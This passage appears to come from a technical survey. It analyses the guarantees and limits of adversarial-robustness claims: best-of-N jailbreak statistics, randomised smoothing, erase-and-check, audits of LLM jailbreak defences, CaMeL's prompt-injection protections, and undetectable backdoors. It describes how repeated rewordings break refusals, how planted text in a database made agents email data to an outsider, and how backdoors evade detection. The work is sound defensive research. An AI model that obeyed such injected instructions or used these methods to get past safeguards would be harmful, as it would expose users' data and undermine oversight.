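The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes independent tries. Suppose one rewording in fifty produces a prompt that works half the time, and the others never work. A random rewording then succeeds with probability 1%, but the result of 300 tries depends on how the attacker spends them:

| How the attacker spends 300 tries | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 300 rewordings, one try each | 95% |
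| 30 rewordings, ten tries each | 45% |
| 1 rewording, 300 tries | 2% |

Attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, sending the same prompt a hundred times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their early experiments, which repeated an unchanged prompt with the model's random sampling switched off. They recommend checking how many of the replies are different.

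Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, a study from September 2026, separates the two kinds of repetition. For a given request, let p(a) be the chance that wording a works on one try. With N random wordings and M tries of each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [average over a of (1 − p(a))^M]^N.

The formula combines the tries of each wording inside the average, then multiplies the averages across separate wordings. When M = 1, it reduces to the simple formula with p equal to the average of p(a).

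### Easy and hard requests

A second correction is needed when success rates differ between requests. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 10% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average is again 1% per try, but after 300 tries the attacker has succeeded on 10% of requests, while the formula gives 95%. Putting an average p into the formula overstates the share of requests broken unless every request has the same p.

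In tests by Zhang and colleagues on one model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and a classifier stopped 95.6%. If every request had the same probability p of being broken on each try, 100 tries would have broken about 18% of requests under SAGE and 99% under the classifier. The actual figures were 12% and 10%. The classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests, so it protected slightly more requests than SAGE even though it let through over twenty times as many individual tries.

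Differences between requests also change how the success rate grows with the number of tries. For one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average over many requests often follows a power law instead, with each tenfold increase in tries reducing the failure rate by the same factor. The easy requests succeed within a few tries, so the remaining failures come mostly from a small number of very hard requests.

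Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If 40% remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% remain after 1,000, whereas only 0.01% would remain if every request had the same p.

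Feng and colleagues' method used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes were less successful than a rival attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

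Biroli disputes the power law. In experiments with up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 prompts, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli's model has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution allows, so success speeds up relative to any fixed power law. When fitted on at most 100 rewordings, Biroli's model predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2 on two target models, while the method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

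Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the finite list of prompts. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average depends on the hardest prompt, and the decline for any one prompt is exponential. The change came later in larger random subsets of the prompts, which supports this explanation. The experiments used open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text. The results give good reason not to assume a fixed exponent, but they are weak evidence of how well a leading commercial product would resist 10,000 attempts.

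Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, 300 tries will produce at least one false success on about 95% of requests. Human reviewers found that only 14% of the replies Biroli's main judge had marked as unsafe on one model were harmful, compared with 79% of those marked by a stricter judge. The exponent still rose under the stricter judge.

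*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the effect by repeatedly sending identical requests. The success rate was 100% with a check only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Even by the lowest figure, the model gave harmful answers to many requests that it refused on another try.

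## What a certificate covers

Testers who repeat an attack 10,000 times have still tried only a sample of the attacks in A. A certificate is a proof about all of them at once. For one input x and a stated set A, it establishes that

∀a∈A: f(x + a) = f(x),

where x + a is the input after the attack. The formula has no quantifier over x, so a certificate for one photograph gives no information about the next. It doesn't mention the correct label either. If a network labels a peacock a scorpion, a certificate may prove that no small change will correct the mistake.

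*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. Exact methods determine whether a successful attack exists, but in 2019 they worked only on networks of moderate size. Conservative methods either prove that no attack exists or decline to answer. They may decline even when the input is safe, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

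### A radius for each input or one radius for all

For images, A usually contains every change δ shorter than some radius r. Two claims about that radius differ in the order of their quantifiers:

∀x ∃r>0 ∀δ shorter than r: f(x + δ) = f(x) (each input has its own radius)

∃r>0 ∀x ∀δ shorter than r: f(x + δ) = f(x) (one radius serves every input)

Mathematicians make the same distinction between pointwise and uniform continuity. The function 1/x is continuous at every positive number, so for each x there is some distance within which the function's value changes by less than 1. At x = 1 that distance is 0.5, but at x = 0.01 it is about 0.0001. The distance keeps shrinking as x approaches zero, so no single distance works for every x, and the function is not uniformly continuous.

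Classifiers behave similarly near the boundary between two labels. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier that assigns the label 1 to numbers above a cut-off of about 0.6946 and 0 to all others. The number 1.0 has a radius of about 0.305, while 0.7 has a radius of about 0.0054. Numbers closer to the cut-off have even smaller radii, and the cut-off itself has none.

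No classifier on real-valued inputs can guarantee that its label stays the same within one fixed radius r of every input, unless it gives every input the same label. A straight line between two inputs with different labels can be divided into steps shorter than r. The label must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are less than r apart. Digital photographs have a smallest possible step, but someone who turns one photograph into another with a different label, changing one pixel value at a time, will still reach a step where the label changes.

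Izza and Marques-Silva show that no single radius works for every input, and that inputs exactly on the boundary have no radius at all. They conclude that robustness certification is futile, which goes too far, because a proof that 0.7 keeps its label under changes of up to 0.005 is still valid. The definition they quote, from Cohen and colleagues, calls a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily obtain, for any input x, a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set around x". That set may depend on x, but the formula Izza and Marques-Silva use to express the definition fixes one distance for all inputs, which reverses the order of the quantifiers.

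A developer can get a uniform radius by letting the classifier abstain. If it abstains in a strip of width r between differently labeled regions, no change shorter than r can turn one label into another.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of input

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. The proof covers every allowed change to those inputs, but the inputs are only a sample. In the cut-off example, the five training points (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) all keep their labels under changes of up to 0.0054, but infinitely many other numbers do not.

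Izza and Marques-Silva make this objection to an annual competition for verification tools, which draws its inputs at random. Random sampling is a fair way to estimate how often ordinary users will send an input with a certificate, but a poor guide when the attacker chooses the photograph as well as the change. If certified accuracy is 49%, such an attacker can start from one of the other 51% of inputs.

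The defender can also compute a certificate for each input as it arrives. If an input x′ has a certificate of radius R, any original within R of x′ would have received the same label, so the attacker has not altered the label with a change smaller than R. The label could still be wrong, because the classifier may have mislabeled the original too.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

Randomised smoothing, the noise-and-vote defence discussed earlier, turns a base network f into a smoothed classifier g, which gives x the label that f is most likely to give after random noise. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has three steps:

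1. Make 100 copies of x, adding bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel value, and note the label that f gives most often.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f gives that label. Use the count to compute p, a lower limit on the label's true probability, by a method that overstates it at most 0.1% of the time.
3. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

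Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The proof asks how much damage a change δ could do. Adding δ to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the label with probability at least p before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, it gives the label with probability

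Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the length of the change and Φ converts standard deviations back into a share of the bell curve. In the example, a change of length 0.5 reduces the worst-case probability from 99% to about 91%, and a change of length 1.16 reduces it to 50%. Up to that length the label keeps its majority even for the worst base classifier, so it also does for f. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, which is why the method can handle very large networks.

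Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For every change longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p whose smoothed label changes (∀δ ∃f). The actual network may do much better, and they construct a case in which the smoothed label never changes even though the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

The length of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.0 can turn one value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and shifting each by one step produces a change of length 1.52. A certificate with radius 1.16 does not cover that change, even though no viewer would notice it.

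On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, certified accuracy in 2019 was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii required more noise, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the procedure cannot certify more than about 3.8σ.

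A deployed system can't compute g exactly, so it estimates each label from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within the certified radius and push the vote so close to even that the system often abstains. The certificate guarantees that g's label won't change within that radius, but not that the system will return a label.

### Errors among many certificates

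Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky draw of noise. Among 10,000 certificates, up to ten wrong ones may therefore be expected. The guarantee has the form

∀x: Pr over the noise [the certificate for x is wrong] ≤ 0.001,

which is weaker than a 99.9% chance that every certificate is right. By the union bound, a developer could obtain that stronger guarantee for 10,000 inputs by allowing each certificate an error chance of one in ten million. This costs surprisingly little. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

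Correcting the total number of certificates is enough for reporting accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that converts a count of certificates into a lower limit on true certified accuracy. If 4,900 of 10,000 test images receive correct labels and certificates, the true certified accuracy on the 10,000 images is at least 48.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

Neither calculation allows for a persistent attacker who keeps requesting new certificates for the same input until one is wrong.

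### Erase-and-check

A small change is harder to define for text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) measure it by the number of tokens an attacker adds to a harmful prompt. Their defence, erase-and-check, relies on a filter that classifies text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the defence applies the filter to the whole prompt, then to the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

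The proof is very short. Suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker appends a suffix s of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the defence blocks P + s. In symbols,

∀P that the filter flags, ∀s of at most d tokens: erase-and-check blocks P + s.

For d = 20 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the guarantee covers the same 10⁹⁴ or so strings for which the union bound was useless.

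Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% on harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. A smaller classifier trained for the task reached 100% on 120 test prompts. Both figures are the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked. They don't fall as d grows, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Any weakness shows up on harmless prompts, where each shortened version could cause a false alarm. With Llama 2 and d = 20, the defence passed 97% of harmless prompts.

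An attacker can escape the guarantee by adding 21 tokens. The developer could set d to the length of the longest prompt the system accepts, but would then have to check every possible opening of every prompt. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to a block inserted anywhere and to separate tokens scattered through the prompt, but both cases require more work. In the scattered case, the number of versions to check grows exponentially with d. With the smaller classifier, a check took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

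### Attacks that work through meaning

Many jailbreaks have no suffix to erase. Some place the request in a story or ask the model to play a character without restrictions. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026), tested whether the conditions behind six defences hold for such attacks. Three of the defences come with theorems and three rely on test results. Before examining the data, the auditors wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what its failure would look like. They used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, for a total of 13,800 records.

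Without a defence, four models refused all 100 single-message attacks, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The average attack success rate was 13.33%. With erase-and-check, it was 13.16% at all three settings, which erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. For each prompt, the shortened versions were either all judged safe or all judged unsafe, so erasing text never uncovered a harmful request that the rest of the prompt had hidden.

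This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only attacks that consist of a prompt the filter would flag plus a short addition. But a buyer who sees "92% certified" may expect protection against jailbreaks in general. Although the averages are nearly equal, attack success fell from 56% to 43% on Granite and rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more compliant, so the rise presumably comes from chance in the replies or from the auditors' test setup.

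SmoothLLM, another defence with a theorem, makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt, sends them to the model and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes that changing a few characters in a suffix breaks the attack. Attacks succeeded 15.17% of the time on average under SmoothLLM, but on Phi-4 the defence raised their success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the misspellings weakened the model's refusals without obscuring the request.

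The remaining theorem, about monitors that watch a whole conversation, assumes that scores for harmful content tend to rise once an attack begins. When the auditors split requests over four messages, 42.1% of conversations ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those. The auditors chose the alarm rule themselves because the published monitor did not specify one, so this result is weaker evidence about the original product than the others are.

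None of the attackers adapted to the defences, so these failures are not a worst case.

### CaMeL and stated policies

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts what an agent may do. It uses two language models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted material, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other reads emails and web pages but can only return values, such as a date or a name. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the developer's policies before every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that an injection can therefore change only the value of a variable.

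Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the intended guarantee in two parts. Control-flow integrity means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan made from the user's instruction and other trusted information. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and every tool call also satisfies S:

∀ planted text: the agent follows the trusted plan, and every tool call satisfies S.

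Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in an email. Text planted in the email cannot add a second payment to the plan, but it can supply a false account number. If the policy S is empty, the money goes to the attacker and the guarantee still holds. A policy that allows payments only to saved accounts would prevent this. For each harmful action, somebody could write a policy that blocks it (∀ harm ∃S), but it is much harder to write one policy that blocks every harmful action and still lets the agent do its job (∃S ∀ harm).

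*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists risks that the guarantee does not cover. CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted, so it does not protect a user who is tricked into pasting an attacker's prompt. It does not inspect the final answer, so a summary may repeat a malicious instruction to a human reader. Secrets can also leak indirectly. If a program uses a secret number to decide how many times to fetch a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

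CaMeL also lacks a proof that its tracking is sound. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak that the tracking misses. A program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who controls only planted text does not write the program, so they could exploit this leak only if the program happened to have the right form.

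Garby and colleagues supply the missing kind of proof for a small programming language of their own. Their computer-checked theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code. It guarantees that changing restricted data cannot alter the probability of any output that the data is not allowed to influence, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through exemptions that the program explicitly declares. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

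Guarantees for separate agents may not hold when the agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants and tells a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. All three agents ran CaMeL with no policies. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator copied the resulting text into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as a trusted request, so it added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. The system failed to follow the user's instruction even though each agent followed a plan made from the instruction it had received.

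Their solution sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The failure is rare in those tests, but an attacker who knows how the system works can deliberately try to cause it.

Simplified versions do not inherit the guarantee either. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" gate on agents that run system commands and found no measurable reduction in attacks. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

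### When nobody knows the attack set in advance

Every guarantee so far begins with a stated set, such as changes shorter than R or suffixes of at most d tokens. A developer may instead want protection against "any change that a person would not notice", which nobody can write down exactly. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a learning algorithm needs if it does not know the set U. They look for a guarantee of the form ∃ learner ∀U, in which a single algorithm works for any set. They consider three kinds of access to attacks as replacements for knowledge of U.

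The strongest is a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns a change in U that causes an error or confirms that none exists. One of their algorithms checks each training example with the oracle, corrects the classifier after every error, and repeats until a full pass finds no errors. With enough examples, the resulting classifier will also make few errors on new inputs under attack, if some classifier in the family under consideration makes none.

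This works only if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. For classifiers that compare a number with one of a million possible cut-offs, the dimension is about 20, because each mistake can rule out half the remaining cut-offs. Building the oracle still requires a description of U and a way to search all of it. Montasser and colleagues note that this is generally intractable even for simple sets.

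A developer with an ordinary, imperfect attack program can obtain a weaker guarantee that the trained classifier will make few errors against future attacks from the same program. The attacks may depend on the classifier, but the program that produces them must not learn or change over time. The guarantee does not cover a different attacker, or the same attacker after it has studied the finished classifier.

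The third option is to learn from a real attacker after deployment. The learner sees every successful attack, finds out the correct label and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the family resists all of U, the number of successful attacks is at most the family's Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker knows the current classifier. With a million possible cut-offs, the attacker may succeed about 20 times. If the cut-off can be any real number, there is no finite limit. The guarantee does not cover how much harm each success causes or when the last one will occur.

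## Attacks that exist and attacks that can be found

Impossibility theorems are the reverse of certificates, because they prove that every defence in some family F has a weakness. Their usual form is

∀f∈F ∃x ∃a∈A: B(f, x, a),

sometimes with "for most x" in place of ∃x. Such a theorem need not tell an attacker what a is. The failure may not be harmful either, because that depends on what the theorem's definitions count as a failure.

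### Classifiers too simple for the task

An early result came from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They measure robustness as the average length of the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. For such classifiers, the average has a ceiling that depends only on the data. With two equally common classes and no errors, the argument is short:

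1. If the weights have length 1, an image's distance from the boundary is the distance of its total from the cut-off.
2. One class lies entirely above the cut-off and the other below, so the average distance is half the gap between the two classes' average totals.
3. That gap is at most the distance between the average image of one class and the average image of the other.

Suppose each image has 10 by 10 pixels and shows one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is 0.01 brighter than normal in the vertical-line images and 0.01 darker in the horizontal-line images. The two average images are 0.2 apart, so the ceiling on robustness is 0.1. Changing every pixel by slightly more than 0.01 makes even the best linear classifier mislabel the image, although the line has not moved.

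Here the data are fixed first, then the classifier is chosen, then the perturbation. The limit on robustness applies to every accurate linear classifier, so no training method can raise it, and the developer can exceed it only by using a different kind of classifier. A quadratic classifier, which also multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a visible change. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are unstable when they are too inflexible for their task. Flexibility alone is not enough, though, since deep networks are far more flexible and still misclassify peacocks as scorpions.

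The theorem does not include a method for finding attacks, but attacking a linear classifier requires hardly any search because its weights directly determine the shortest path to its boundary.

### When most points lie near a boundary

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the restriction on the classifier and put one on the data instead. In their simplest case, the inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take any classifier, and any class whose label it gives to at most half the sphere. A random point x from that class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

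1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. V is 2 if the class is spread evenly over half the sphere. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives at least 24% in 101 dimensions and over 99% in 1,001.

The reason is that the points that receive other labels cover at least half the sphere, and in high dimensions almost every point of the sphere lies close to any region that large. The perturbation may depend on both the classifier and the point, and the proof gives no way to compute it. Shafahi and colleagues mention that finding it might be too hard in practice.

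A classifier would be right to change its label on some of these "adversarial examples". Bastounis and colleagues describe a sphere whose northern half is class A and southern half class B. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of evenly spread points have a first coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, so they lie near the equator. A small move takes most of them into the other hemisphere, where a perfect classifier changes its label because the true class has changed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates theorems about changed predictions from theorems about real errors. Theorems about real errors assume a classifier that already makes some mistakes and show that most points lie near a misclassified point.

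The assumption about density is also doubtful for photographs. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed probability is

1 − U × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the class's highest density. Take ε = 10, which for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to changing every value by 6 or 7 steps out of 255. The formula then guarantees something as long as U is below about 10²⁷⁴. That sounds generous, but a class confined to half the range of each of the photograph's 150,000 or so values would have a density of about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰.

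To test whether having more pixels makes images easier to attack, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the basic limit on robustness unchanged, because the perturbation needed grows in step with the image. Small colour photographs with about as many values as the enlarged digits were much easier to attack, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

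*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration in real datasets from samples and found that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, so more robust classifiers may be possible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) belongs to a related line of work that makes its assumption about the network instead of the data, but a network with random weights is a poor model of a trained one.

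### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight α. A sentence typical of that source shifts the odds towards it, as evidence does under Bayes's rule. If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, a prompt of about

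(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within η of the ill-behaved source's.

Measurements on Llama models put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight α of about one in 500 million, yet a three-sentence prompt is enough for η = 0.01. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by less than half a sentence.

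The prompt is chosen after the model is fixed. The proof also gives a method for writing the prompt, by drawing sentences from the ill-behaved source. An attacker has no direct access to that source, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to display the behaviour and used its sentences. A few of them were enough to make the original model display the behaviour too.

The paper's summary applies the result to any behaviour that has "a finite probability of being exhibited", but the theorem also requires that the ill-behaved source stay ill-behaved after every prompt and that its sentences remain distinguishable from the other source's. If a model gives a bad reply by chance one time in a million, whatever the prompt, the behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely.

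Since language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, the conclusion depends on the mixture assumption. The experiments support that assumption for attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, but they are weak evidence about detailed help with a cyberattack, which requires knowledge as well as a change of attitude. A low behaviour score need not mean a dangerous reply, and the theorem covers only the model alone. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

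### The Defense Trilemma

A developer might instead put a wrapper D in front of the model to rewrite dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give each prompt x a danger score s(x) and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They require D to leave safe prompts unchanged and to be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. They prove that D cannot then bring every prompt below τ. Roughly:

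1. Follow an unbroken path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. At the edge of the safe region is a prompt z with a score of exactly τ.
2. There are safe prompts as close to z as we like, and D leaves all of them unchanged.
3. Because D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too.

Step 1 does not depend on the wrapper, so the same z gets past every such wrapper. This is ∃z ∀D, which is stronger than ∀D ∃z. An attacker who could compute the score could find z by repeatedly halving the path.

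But z is a very mild failure, because its score only equals the threshold. Suppose each prompt is a number that equals its own danger score. The wrapper that replaces every number above τ with τ is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and lets nothing above the threshold through. A developer who sets τ slightly below the level where harm begins loses nothing by letting through a prompt that scores exactly τ.

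To prove that some prompts stay above τ, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the danger score rises in some direction faster than the wrapper can lower it. They report that this condition held in two of the three models they tested, and that the third had no unsafe region.

The proofs have passed the proof checker Lean, so the open question is how many real defences meet the conditions. Text consists of separate strings, and the unbroken path may run through points that correspond to no string. A filter that blocks some prompts outright is not continuous. In a version for finite sets of prompts, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must send two different prompts to the same rewrite. This is hardly a defect, since a wrapper may deliberately replace every dangerous prompt with one harmless sentence. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, output filters and human review from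 their result.

### Adversarial and random perturbations

An attack may be easy to find by calculation but almost impossible to find by chance. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of search in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used the gradient to look for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. Where they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long and counted the image as changed if any altered its label.

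| Test images | Accuracy | Adversarial attack found | Changed at random, 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

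The random columns give shares of the vulnerable images only. The first three rows are medians over networks that each have two output categories, while the ImageNet networks have 1,000.

For nine in ten of the CIFAR-10 images, ∃a B(f, x, a) is true, but a tester using random noise of twice the necessary length would have found almost none of the failures. In the talk *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) showed an aeroplane photograph whose classification changed under 4 of 2,000 random perturbations. A tester who tried a hundred such perturbations would have had about an 18% chance of seeing any failure.

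Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with a flat boundary at distance ε from the image. If a perturbation is drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, its chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one direction that matters, while the gradient points straight along it. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ = 5ε, the formula gives each random try a success probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed. In fact, they succeeded on 2.6% of the vulnerable images. Either the real boundaries curve, or shorter attacks exist than the ones the team found. The model explains the direction of the gap but greatly overestimates its size.

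Training CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images reduced their accuracy without making them much less vulnerable. Sutton and colleagues also treat their result as evidence against certificates that rely on random noise. That criticism is fair when people use noise to search for attacks, but randomised smoothing uses it in a proof.

### One layer of quantifiers and two

Complexity theorists classify the difficulty of computational problems, such as finding an attack, partly by the quantifiers in them. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The question "Does this image have an adversarial perturbation?" is in NP because anyone can run the network on a proposed perturbation and look at the label. It has one layer of quantifiers, ∃a.

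Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied ReLU networks, a common type built from sums, multiplications by constants and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that this question is NP-complete for such networks, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP. The developer's question has two layers:

∃θ ∀a∈A: f_θ(x + a) = f_θ(x),

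where θ stands for the network's weights. If somebody proposes a θ, there is no obvious quick check, because confirming it means ruling out every attack. This question is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p"), even if the network has to be robust at only one image. Most complexity theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ problems to be strictly harder, so that even a machine that answered every NP question instantly could not solve them all efficiently.

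The proofs use the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. Take the formula "(u or v) and (u or not v)", where the developer sets u, the attacker sets v, and the attacker wants the formula to be false. If u is false, the attacker wins. If u is true, the formula holds whatever v is. The attacker needs one bad v for a given u, while the developer needs a u that has no bad v. With many variables, both searches can become enormous. (The developer's problem also includes a rule about which weights are allowed. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would usually solve it, since the network would then ignore its input.)

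NP-hardness might seem to protect networks from attack, but it is a claim about the worst case. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone in the field believes, then

∀ fast algorithm ∃ network and image on which it fails.

A defender would want the reverse order, in which one network defeats every fast algorithm. No network can do that at an image where it is vulnerable, because a program that prints a working perturbation is fast. Marro and Lombardi tested small networks and took the best result of seven ordinary attack programs for each image. These perturbations were on average only 2% to 5% longer than the shortest possible.

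Σ₂ᵖ-hardness also does not mean that any particular defender must fail. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why new attacks keep breaking published defences. They may be right, but they also list more ordinary reasons, namely that an attacker can study the finished system and concentrate on one input, while a defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

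The asymmetry reverses if the defender moves last. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every input on arrival to check whether a change of at most ε would alter the label. Like a certificate computed on arrival, this detects any image moved across the boundary by less than ε. An attacker who makes larger changes must find an altered image whose whole neighbourhood has the wrong label, which is an ∃∀ problem and Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The defender must now solve an NP-hard problem for every input. The check would also flag any unaltered image within ε of a boundary.

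### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every random key, not only in the worst case. With such problems, an attack can exist for every input and be easy for one party to compute but infeasible for everyone else.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can alter any application slightly so that the bank approves it. The order of choices is

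∃ backdoor method ∀ efficient detector: the detector does barely better than guessing whether a classifier has a backdoor.

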